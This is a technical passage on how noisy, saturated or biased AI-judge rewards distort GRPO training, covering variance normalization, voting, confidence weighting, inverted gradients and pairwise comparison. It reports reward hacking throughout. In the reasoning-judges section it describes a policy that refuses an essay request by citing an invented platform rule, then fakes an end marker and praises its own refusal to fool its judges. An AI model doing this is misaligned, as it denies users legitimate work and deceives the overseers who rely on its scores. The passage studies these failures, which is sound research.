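Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response differs from the rest and 0.5 if they split evenly, so the division can favour one mixed group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the standard deviation of a mixed group can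 range from 0.33 to 4.5, a factor of nearly 14. With fractional scores, it can be close to zero. The probability-weighted scores that break ties between responses therefore also expose training to more amplification.

Their own example comes from training a model to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit requests that several people had answered. Suppose the reward for a title is the share of people who named it, and only one of eight generated lists contains a title that anyone named. After the division, a title named by one person out of 40 earns the same advantage as a title named by all 40. In practice the damage was smaller than this suggests. One run with such rewards became unstable, but when they also controlled the length of the lists, training worked better with the division than without it.

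Wang and colleagues also found evidence against removing the division when they compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on four tasks with automatically checked rewards. The two methods scored within a point of each other on three tasks, but on FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice, GRPO succeeded 70.9% of the time and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. This may be because success in this game is rare at first, and the division makes a lone success in a group count for more. It also enlarges the effect of a stray 9, because the algorithm can't distinguish one from a rare success.

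Removing the division also can't help much if a judge compresses the scores in every group equally. All the advantages then shrink by roughly the same factor, and optimizers such as Adam largely cancel that by rescaling the updates. Removing the division helps most when scores are widely spread in some of a batch's groups and close together in others.

Another option is to keep the division but skip groups with little variation. Wang and colleagues rank the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and keep the top ones, up to a set share of the total variance. This raised GRPO's average on the four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%. A group with a lone 9 has a variance of 0.11, compared with 8 for the group scored 2, 6, 6 and 10, so the filter would usually drop it. But the method relies on high variance reflecting quality. When Wang and colleagues made moves in FrozenLake more random,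 filtering helped at up to 50% randomness but not at 80% or above.

### Judging each response several times

Averaging $K$ independent scores per response divides the variance of the errors by $K$, which improves the ratio of quality to noise when the responses differ in quality. But if the responses are equally good and GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, averaging can make the problem worse because exact ties become rarer. Suppose the judge scores each of the eight responses five times, with the same 10% chance of a stray 9 each time. The averages tie in only about 1.5% of groups, almost always because all 40 scores are 10. In the other 98.5%, the averages differ slightly, and the division scales these differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

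Taking the most common of the five scores works much better here. A response then gets a 9 only if at least three of its five scores are 9s, and only about 7% of groups contain such a response. But voting also removes real differences. If a judge gives one response a 10 in 90% of its judgements and another a 10 in only 70%, averaging usually separates them, but with voting both will usually get a 10.

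Patel and colleagues trained with majority votes over 1, 8, 16 and 32 scores. Going from one score to 16 raised the trained model's win rate against the original model only from 53.2% to a peak of 54.6%, and the win rate dipped slightly with 32. They used an algorithm that divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't show how much voting would help when dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small score differences.

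Their own method, ODRPO, needs only one score per response. It turns a 1–10 score into yes-or-no questions about whether the score is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It then calculates an advantage for each question and adds them up. In a group scored 9, 10, 10 and 10, only the last question separates the responses, so the 9 gets −1.73. In the group scored 2, 6, 6 and 10, eight questions separate them, and the 2 gets −9.24. Groups with widely spread scores therefore regain their greater influence on the update, even though each question's advantage is still divided by the standard deviation.

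The full method also gives less weight to questions that nearly every response passes. With GRPO's form of the calculation, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over three benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.1% and Qwen3-4B's from 44.2% to 44.9%. These gains are small enough that confirming them would take more training runs.

### Using confidence and disagreement

A method called RaRE, from *Judging the Judges*, uses two different judges and reduces noise in two ways. Each judge reads the rubric and gives a rating from 1 to 5, and the software records the probability of every rating. From these it calculates an average and a variance, and it weights each judge by

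$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a score of 4 and 10% to a 5, while the other is split evenly between 2 and 5. Their averages are 4.1 and 3.5, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.31. The weighted average is 3.95, while the plain average is 3.8.

The second step removes responses on which the judges strongly disagree. If their ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the software replaces the response's reward with the average of the rest of its group, which makes its advantage zero. In the medical experiments this affected about 5% of responses. These are the scores on HealthBench after training Qwen3-4B-Base:

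| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging and confidence weighting beat the best single judge only when the software also dropped cases where the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini did some of the training and also the final grading, but RaRE still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the responses.

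The result depends heavily on the cut-off. On a 1,000-prompt part of HealthBench, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.301 with the cut-off at 1.0 points, 0.330 at 1.2 and 0.273 at 1.4. A smooth effect would be unlikely to vary this erratically, so some of the variation may be luck in individual training runs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five runs.

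RaRE also handles the stray 9 poorly, because a one-point disagreement falls below the cut-off and the response stays in the group. Dropping a response with a large disagreement can even make the remaining small differences count for more, because it lowers the group's standard deviation.

### Keeping only stable criteria

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, look for noise in each criterion of a rubric. They have the judge check every criterion five times for each of 16 responses. Let $q$ be the chance that the judge says a given response meets the criterion. The variance of a single verdict $v$ then splits into two parts:

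$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(q)$ measures stable differences between responses, and the other term measures the judge's inconsistency. Averaging $K$ verdicts divides only the inconsistency by $K$. The method keeps a criterion if the stable differences are sufficiently likely to be at least as large as the remaining noise.

Suppose every response has a 90% chance of passing a nearly saturated criterion. The stable variance, which is the variance in pass probability across responses, is zero. If each response's score is the average of five judgments, those averages have a variance of 0.09/5, or 0.018. All of it is noise, so the method should drop the criterion. If half the responses have a 90% chance of passing and half have a 10% chance, the noise is the same but the stable variance is 0.16, so the method should keep the criterion.

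In training on HealthBench, the judge's verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the criteria. Dropping the unreliable criteria raised the score from 46.2% to 49.7% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 69.7% to 74.3% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The comparison runs also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria rather than from the extra judging. Going from five verdicts to seven took 40% more judgements and changed scores by at most 0.54 points.

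Yin and colleagues also tried making the judge more consistent by always taking its most probable next word. The verdicts became more stable, but their agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when the judge sampled its words and reasoned at length.

If no criterion passes the test, the method restores all of them, so a prompt on which the policy has mastered every criterion can still produce an update made of noise. The published algorithm limits the size of that update by subtracting the group's mean from each score without dividing by the standard deviation.

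### How much noise training can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can succeed even with quite noisy rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with three tests per problem. In the main experiment, they corrupted the rewards by reversing every test result for a whole group at once. The policy scored 0.890 on 90 other problems when trained on clean rewards. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 0.02. The true drops could be larger because there were so few problems and runs. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a drop of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

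The mathematics explains much of this tolerance. Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)\,A_i + p\,(-A_i) = (1 - 2p)\,A_i$$

At 20% noise, the policy gets 60% of the original advantage on average, and still in the right direction.

A saturated judge makes a different kind of error, because the stray 9 creates a difference where none exists. Reversing the whole group cannot do this. If all eight programs are correct, the reversal turns eight passes into eight failures, and every advantage remains zero.

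Plesner and colleagues also tested noise that struck responses separately. All four kinds below had a 10% rate and the same effect on a response's average reward:

| What the noise reversed | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.863 |
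| A single test for one response | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Reversing all tests for one response is the closest match to the stray 9, because in a group of eight correct programs it produces the same pattern of advantages, including the −2.65. This reversal lowered the best score by 0.036, about four times the loss from reversing whole groups, though only two runs tested it. The policy still improved greatly from its starting score of 0.487. Noise-only groups therefore seem to slow learning without stopping it, as long as other groups contain real differences.

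Real differences between programs stayed large in this experiment, because passing one more of the three tests raised a program's reward by a third of the full range. A saturated judge compresses those differences, so the same amount of noise does more harm. The corruption in the experiment was also random and changed each time a problem came up, so the errors could cancel out.

The errors of real judges may not cancel out. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the policy reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the policy's true score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Random noise alone would probably not produce this pattern, which fits the systematic errors covered in "When the training signal points the wrong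 way".

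## When the training signal points the wrong way

A policy can get worse while its judge's scores keep rising. Random scoring errors are an unlikely explanation, because they favour the worse response in some groups and the better response in others. The judge must be making errors that consistently favour worse responses. A score ceiling can contribute to this bias but cannot cause it alone.

### Chance errors and inverted gradients

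If a judge happens to underrate the best response in a group, GRPO makes that response less likely. This is a chance sign error, and the next group may correct it. An inverted gradient is an update that, on average, makes worse responses more likely than better ones. For a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$ to the same prompt, the average advantages are then in the wrong order:

$$\mathbb{E}[A(y^+)] < \mathbb{E}[A(y^-)]$$

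The averages cover the judge's random errors and the different groups in which the two responses could appear.

More data averages out a judge's chance errors, but it also makes a judge that usually prefers the worse response more certain to favour it overall. Suppose a noisy judge gives the better of two responses the higher score in 58% of groups. Over 100 groups, it will favour the better response in a majority about 94% of the time. A judge that is right in only 42% of groups will favour the worse response in a majority equally often.

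### Why a ceiling and equal noise can't reverse the order

Suppose a judge adds a random error $\varepsilon$ to a response's true quality $q$ and records anything above the maximum $b$ as $b$. If $q_2$ is greater than $q_1$, then for any value of the error

$$\min(q_1 + \varepsilon,\, b) \;\le\; \min(q_2 + \varepsilon,\, b)$$

If the judge's errors have the same distribution for both responses, the better response's average score is at least as high as the worse one's. Rounding doesn't change this, because it never puts a lower number above a higher one. The ceiling can shrink the difference between the averages to zero but can't make it negative.

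If the errors are normally distributed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also preserves the order. For any two scores the responses receive, the better response is at least as likely to have the higher one, and swapping them wouldn't change the group's standard deviation.

An inversion therefore needs a further cause. The noise may differ between responses, or the judge may reward something other than quality.

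### Unequal noise under a cap

Suppose one response is worth 9.9 and another 10.2, on a scale that stops at 10. Noise of plus or minus 1.5, each equally likely, changes the average scores as follows:

| Where the noise falls | Average score, response worth 9.9 | Average score, response worth 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response | 9.9 | 10 |
| Both responses | 9.2 | 9.35 |
| Only the worse response | 9.2 | 10 |
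| Only the better response | 9.9 | 9.35 |

In the last row, the better response scores 8.7 half the time. It would score 11.7 the other half, but the ceiling cuts this to 10, so its average is 9.35. The ceiling removes upward errors without removing the downward errors that would otherwise balance them. In this example, any noise greater than 0.4 points on the better response reverses the order.

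GRPO then trains the model toward the worse responses. In a group with four better and four worse responses, the worse ones have an average advantage of +0.45 and the better ones −0.45. Preference pairs are safer when the judge gives fractional scores, since the better response wins half of them, 10 to 9.9, and loses the rest, 8.7 to 9.9. But if the judge gives only whole numbers, 9.9 becomes 10 and 8.7 becomes 9, so half the pairs tie and the worse response wins all the others.

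Averaging several scores per response doesn't help here. It brings the two averages closer to 9.9 and 9.35, so the worse response gets the higher score more consistently.

Human ratings can go wrong in the same way. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) studied what happens when researchers treat ratings such as 1 to 5 as exact measurements. They surveyed three psychology journals, and every article that analysed such ratings did this. They showed that the group with the higher true average can have the lower recorded average, and that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. The recorded average depends on both the true average and the spread of the underlying values, so they recommend a statistical model that estimates the two separately.

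An AI judge's scores are plausibly noisier for some responses than for others. A judge might score a conventional answer consistently but give an ambitious one varying scores. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues described earlier, repeated scores for a single response had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. But an inversion also requires the better responses near the ceiling to have the noisier scores, and that experiment didn't test for this.

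### A bias that survives compression

A judge may also reward something unrelated to quality, such as length. Suppose a short response is better than a long one by 0.5 points, and the judge adds 0.1 to the long one for its length. The short response still scores 0.4 higher. If the judge compresses the quality gap to 0.05 but still adds 0.1 for length, the long response scores 0.05 higher despite being worse. In a GRPO group with two responses of each kind, the long ones then get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1.

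The order reverses only when the length bonus exceeds the compressed quality gap, so the bonus must shrink less than the gap does. If both shrank to a tenth of their size, the bonus would be 0.01 and the better response would still score higher. A reversal can happen when a judge's quality scores barely differ and length determines the ranking.

A bias inside the judge can dominate a saturated reward through the same arithmetic as the length penalty in the earlier example. The developer had added that penalty and could log it separately, but the judge's bias is part of the quality score and doesn't show up in the logs.

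*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, provides evidence that judges still prefer longer responses when quality is about equal. When human annotators called a comparison a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Some of the longer responses may have been slightly better in ways that the annotators didn't think justified a preference. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses much more than the annotators did, but two of the smaller judges favoured them slightly less.

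*LLM Judges as Raters* found the other factor, compression, in scores for Brazilian essays. The judges narrowed the gap between the weakest and strongest fifths of essays by 278 points, and adding the same number of points to every score can't restore it. Neither study measured compression and length bias in the same scores, so they don't show how often the two combine to reverse a ranking.

### Why errors among the best responses matter most

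A theorem by Zhang and colleagues shows how much damage a judge does by misordering the best responses. As in DPO, the policy maximises its score minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting policy, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the starting policy's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

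Let $R$ be the true quality of a random response from the starting policy, and let $f(R)$ be the score the judge gives it. After training, the average true quality is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,e^{f(R)/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{f(R)/\beta}\right]}$$

The theorem makes two further assumptions. First, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, which amounts to measuring each response by its percentile among the starting policy's responses. Average quality is then also the win rate against the starting policy. Second, the judge's scores have the same distribution as the true values, so the judge may give scores to the wrong responses but uses the scale correctly overall. The policy then drifts equally far whatever mistakes the judge makes, and the average quality becomes

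$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the response that the judge scores $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight of that score in the average. The exponential gives far more weight to high scores. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest score. If the judge ranks responses correctly, these are the best responses, and the average quality approaches 1. If the judge reverses the order of the top share $c$, the highest score goes to the worst response in that share, and the average quality approaches $1-c$.

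If the judge instead gives the top share identical scores, the second assumption fails, so the calculation has to use the first formula. Everything below the tied responses loses its weight as $\beta$ shrinks. The tied responses keep their original proportions, because the judge gives no reason to prefer one to another. The average quality is therefore the average between $1-c$ and 1:

$$\frac{1}{c}\int_{1-c}^{1} r\,dr = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

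The starting policy's average quality is 0.5, and these are the limits after training:

| Share affected, $c$ | Correct judge | Top share tied | Top share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ties and reversals also affect the policy differently as optimization gets stronger. Average quality changes in proportion to the covariance between quality and score among the policy's current responses. That covariance can't be negative if the judge never scores a worse response above a better one, so ties can stop the policy from improving but don't make it worse. When the judge ranks the top 20% in reverse, average quality climbs to about 0.85 and then falls back towards 0.80. The policy first learns to avoid poor responses, which the judge ranks correctly, and then learns to prefer the worst of the top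 20%.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that, at moderate drift, the result is close to the optimum if the judge ranks the best 10% of responses correctly, even when it misorders all the others.

The theorem describes the best policy for a given penalty, but GRPO may not reach that policy. It also assumes that responses of equal quality always get the same score, so it doesn't cover judges whose scores are noisy or favour longer responses.

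Real rubrics can be much worse at comparing strong responses than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their initial rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a strong one. The second figure counts every tie as an error, so it can fall below 50% even if the rubrics beat chance on the pairs that didn't tie. If 30% of the pairs had tied, for example, the rubrics would have agreed with the judge on 58% of the others. The result is therefore compatible with a ceiling and doesn't establish an inversion. The section "Harder criteria and harder prompts" covers the attempts to refine these rubrics.

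### When a judge accepts more bad responses than good ones

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the condition for inversion is simple. The true-positive rate is the share of good responses it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that training depends on the difference between them, which statisticians call Youden's index:

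$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one 0, the average reward of good responses is the true-positive rate and that of bad responses is the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. In large groups, the gap between their average advantages is therefore $J/\sigma$. These are the gaps when half the responses are good:

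| Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | $J$ | $\sigma$ | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.50 | +1.60 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.17 | +0.23 |
| 95% | 99% | −0.04 | 0.17 | −0.23 |

The last two judges both accept 97% of responses overall and have identical saturation rates, but one improves the policy and the other makes it worse. The small standard deviation enlarges the effect of a four-point difference. About 78% of groups of eight would contain no rejections and so cause no update, which makes the gap smaller but doesn't change its sign.

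In Rad and colleagues' model, training with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect judge, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero the policy drifts, and when it is negative bad responses take over. The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

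The experiment used artificial noise, but real judges make some mistakes more often than others. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good responses, 20% of ordinary bad ones and 100% of one rare kind of bad response. Training first removes the ordinary bad responses, so the policy improves. The rare kind then makes up a growing share of the remaining bad responses, and the false-positive rate rises towards 100%. $J$ therefore falls towards −0.05, and the policy gets worse once $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues also note that the true-positive and false-positive rates may change as the policy does, so a judge that passes a test before training can cause an inversion later.

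Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy learns to earn high rewards without producing what the developer wanted. This can happen anywhere on the reward scale, so a falling true score is not by itself evidence of a ceiling.

### Wrong advantage signs during training

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often advantages had the wrong sign. They treated the verdicts of a stronger "gold" model as true quality and trained a smaller reward model on its preferences. They then trained policies against the reward model using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

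The share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew during training. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50%. The reward model's scores kept rising while the gold judge's scores collapsed. Random errors would explain a policy that stopped improving but not one that got steadily worse, so the errors probably had a consistent direction or were largest where the reward model gave the largest advantages.

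Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less influence to advantages whose sign could easily flip. The reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates a weighted sum of them. The method works out the smallest change in the weights that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $h_j$ is the response's features and $\bar h$ is the group's average. A response with a small advantage and unusual features has a fragile sign. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a cut-off, so the least reliable advantages even change sign. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the policy's response to one written by a person:

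| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction tasks, ordinary training made both policies worse. SignCert-PO prevented the decline, but on summaries its benefit ranged from very large to none. With a very weak drift penalty, the gold score collapsed under both methods. The results support the view that wrong signs contribute to reward hacking, although Ono and colleagues assume this from the start and don't isolate it as the cause.

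This was reward hacking with a reward model whose scores had no upper limit. It also shows that removing GRPO's division isn't enough to prevent a policy from getting worse. SignCert-PO needs the reward model's internal features, so it can't be applied directly to a judge that only returns a score.

### Credit for missing content

A judge can also award rubric points for content that a response doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

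Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. Both times, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel scored different prompts from those used in training and counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed. Each configuration had a single training run, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

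To test whether the judges relied on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. Another model deleted the content that a criterion required. As a control, it deleted only generic statements from the same responses. The table shows how often the judge still awarded the credit:

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
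| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The differences of 11 and 25 percentage points are similar to Youden's index, although they come only from responses that had already earned the credit. Both are positive, so on average the judges still scored responses with the required content higher. The deletions alone therefore don't show an inverted gradient, but they do show that a criterion can behave as if it were saturated when some responses don't meet it, even if the total reward is far below its maximum.

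Mistakenly awarding points to one response can reverse the sign of its advantage. Suppose four responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, but the judge gave the first response 0.2 for content it doesn't contain. Its score is 0.1 above the group's mean, so training makes it more likely. With the error corrected, it scores 0.5, which is 0.05 below the new mean, so training should have made it less likely.

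Fan and Yoon address this by having the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it. The response receives the lowest of the three scores as credit for that criterion. Removing the content and evidence checks lowered accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult clinical conversations, from 13.02 to 11.80. The effect is small and would need repeated runs to confirm.

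### A rubric that rewards the wrong things

Even a judge that applies a rubric accurately can make the policy worse if the rubric omits important faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of rubric criteria.

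The panel then compared responses from the trained model with those from the original. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges assessed overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges' ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
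| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is only a correlation and that retraining with different weights would be a better test.

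This failure occurred well below the rubric's ceiling. The share of the inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to only 42.5%, so the rubric still had plenty of room to separate responses, but it separated them by something other than overall quality. A longer scale or more decimal places would not have fixed that.

### Is a stronger judge enough?

A more accurate judge helps. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. During the medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate judge. Overall quality also fell less with GPT-OSS-120B, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead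 of 1.65 in science. It still fell because a more accurate judge doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better if they reason before scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Each small judge's probability-weighted average score then served as the reward for training policies with GRPO.

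In these runs, most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually reached the ceiling, a score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but the gold judge's scores for them first rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A drift penalty and rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either.

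The hacking may have caused the ceiling, since a policy that learns to fool its judge will get top scores. The ceiling also can't have been complete while the policies were getting worse. Most of the runs had no drift penalty, so a group with identical rewards would not have changed the policy. Small differences below 9 must have remained, and GRPO's division would have enlarged them. The experiment doesn't show how much this contributed to the decline.

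Some of the reasoning judges produced policies that scored highly with the gold judge too. This wasn't simply because those judges agreed with it more often. The table measures agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
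| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rise to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rise to a high level |

The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results. Testing a judge on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will work once a policy starts to optimize against it.

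The high scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal as correct. All 100 examples they inspected used this strategy. The gold judge kept scoring such responses highly even after the researchers added rules to its instructions targeting this strategy. The small judge may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why the same strategy worked on both.

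The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, and ranked above Gemini 2.5. A second AI judge can therefore miss an inversion that a person would notice after reading a few responses.

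## Forced ranking and pairwise comparison

A judge that gives two responses a 10 may still be able to pick the better one, as GPT-5 usually did in Landesberg's experiment. Asking for a choice instead of a number removes the maximum score. Psychologists, employers and exam boards used this method long before AI judges existed.

### Comparison before AI judges

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the law of comparative judgment. It assumes that an essay makes a slightly different impression each time someone reads it, and that the impressions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the impressions of essays A and B vary independently, the chance that a reader prefers A is

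$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of comparisons. A researcher can infer the one-point gap from the 76% even if no reader has given a mark. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one and makes similar predictions.

Leniency doesn't affect the result of this formula, because adding 3 points to both essays leaves the difference unchanged. The formula also has no maximum score, so unequal noise can't reverse the ranking as it can under a cap. In the earlier example, a response worth 10.2 got a lower average score than one worth 9.9 because the ceiling cut off its upward errors. In Thurstone's formula, noise moves the win rate towards 50% but never past it. If only the better response has noise, with a standard deviation of 1.5,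 it still wins 58% of the time. When two essays are equally good, though, a reader who has to choose can only guess.

Some exam boards have tried comparisons in place of marks. Whitehouse and Pollitt describe one such system in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*. Examiners see two candidates' work in a web browser and choose the better piece. Software then fits a logistic model to the decisions and places all the work on one scale. The system is adaptive, meaning it uses the results so far to pair pieces that seem similar in quality, because comparing a superb essay with a terrible one would add almost no information.

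Studies of adaptive comparative judgement reported very high reliability, but Bramley showed in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate the figure. In simulations, reliability could exceed 0.8 even when the decisions were random. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* calls the method a game-changing innovation, but it too traces the inflation to the adaptive part of the algorithm.

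Suppose all the essays are equal and every decision is a coin toss. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them with other early winners. They win only about half of these later comparisons, but their estimated quality stays high because their opponents are also rated highly. They rarely meet the early losers again, so the estimates still show a difference in quality that came from luck. An AI training run that chose each round's pairs from the previous round's winners would run the same risk.

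Employers have used forced distributions to counter generous ratings, requiring managers to put a fixed share of their staff in each grade. Some companies dismiss the people at the bottom. Scullen and colleagues simulated such dismissals over 30 years. According to Newswise, a press-release service, the average yearly improvement in the workforce's potential was about 16% in the first two years, 2% in year six, 1% in year ten and zero after year 20. One likely reason is that the remaining employees differed less, so replacing the lowest-ranked ones brought little improvement. The simulation did not measure effects on morale or on the company's overall performance.

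In *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems*, Bull, Schleicher and Green (2008) found across two experiments that raters considered forced distributions harder and less fair than an ordinary scale, especially when performance varied less. Cardinaels and Feichter (2021) argue in *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives* that forced ratings are less likely to improve performance when supervisors assess subjective qualities. Similar conditions arise in training with AI judges, because developers mostly use the judges for subjective qualities and a policy's responses become more alike as training removes the bad ones.

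### Turning comparisons into rewards

To use comparisons in GRPO, a developer can have the judge compare every pair of responses in a group. Each response's reward is then its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{comparisons won by response } i}{G-1}$$

The advantage formula stays the same but uses win rates instead of scores. The table shows what happens to a group with one bad response if the comparisons agree with the scores.

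| Response | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 9.8 | +0.55 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 9.9 | +0.58 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| D | 10.0 | +0.61 | 1 | +1.34 |

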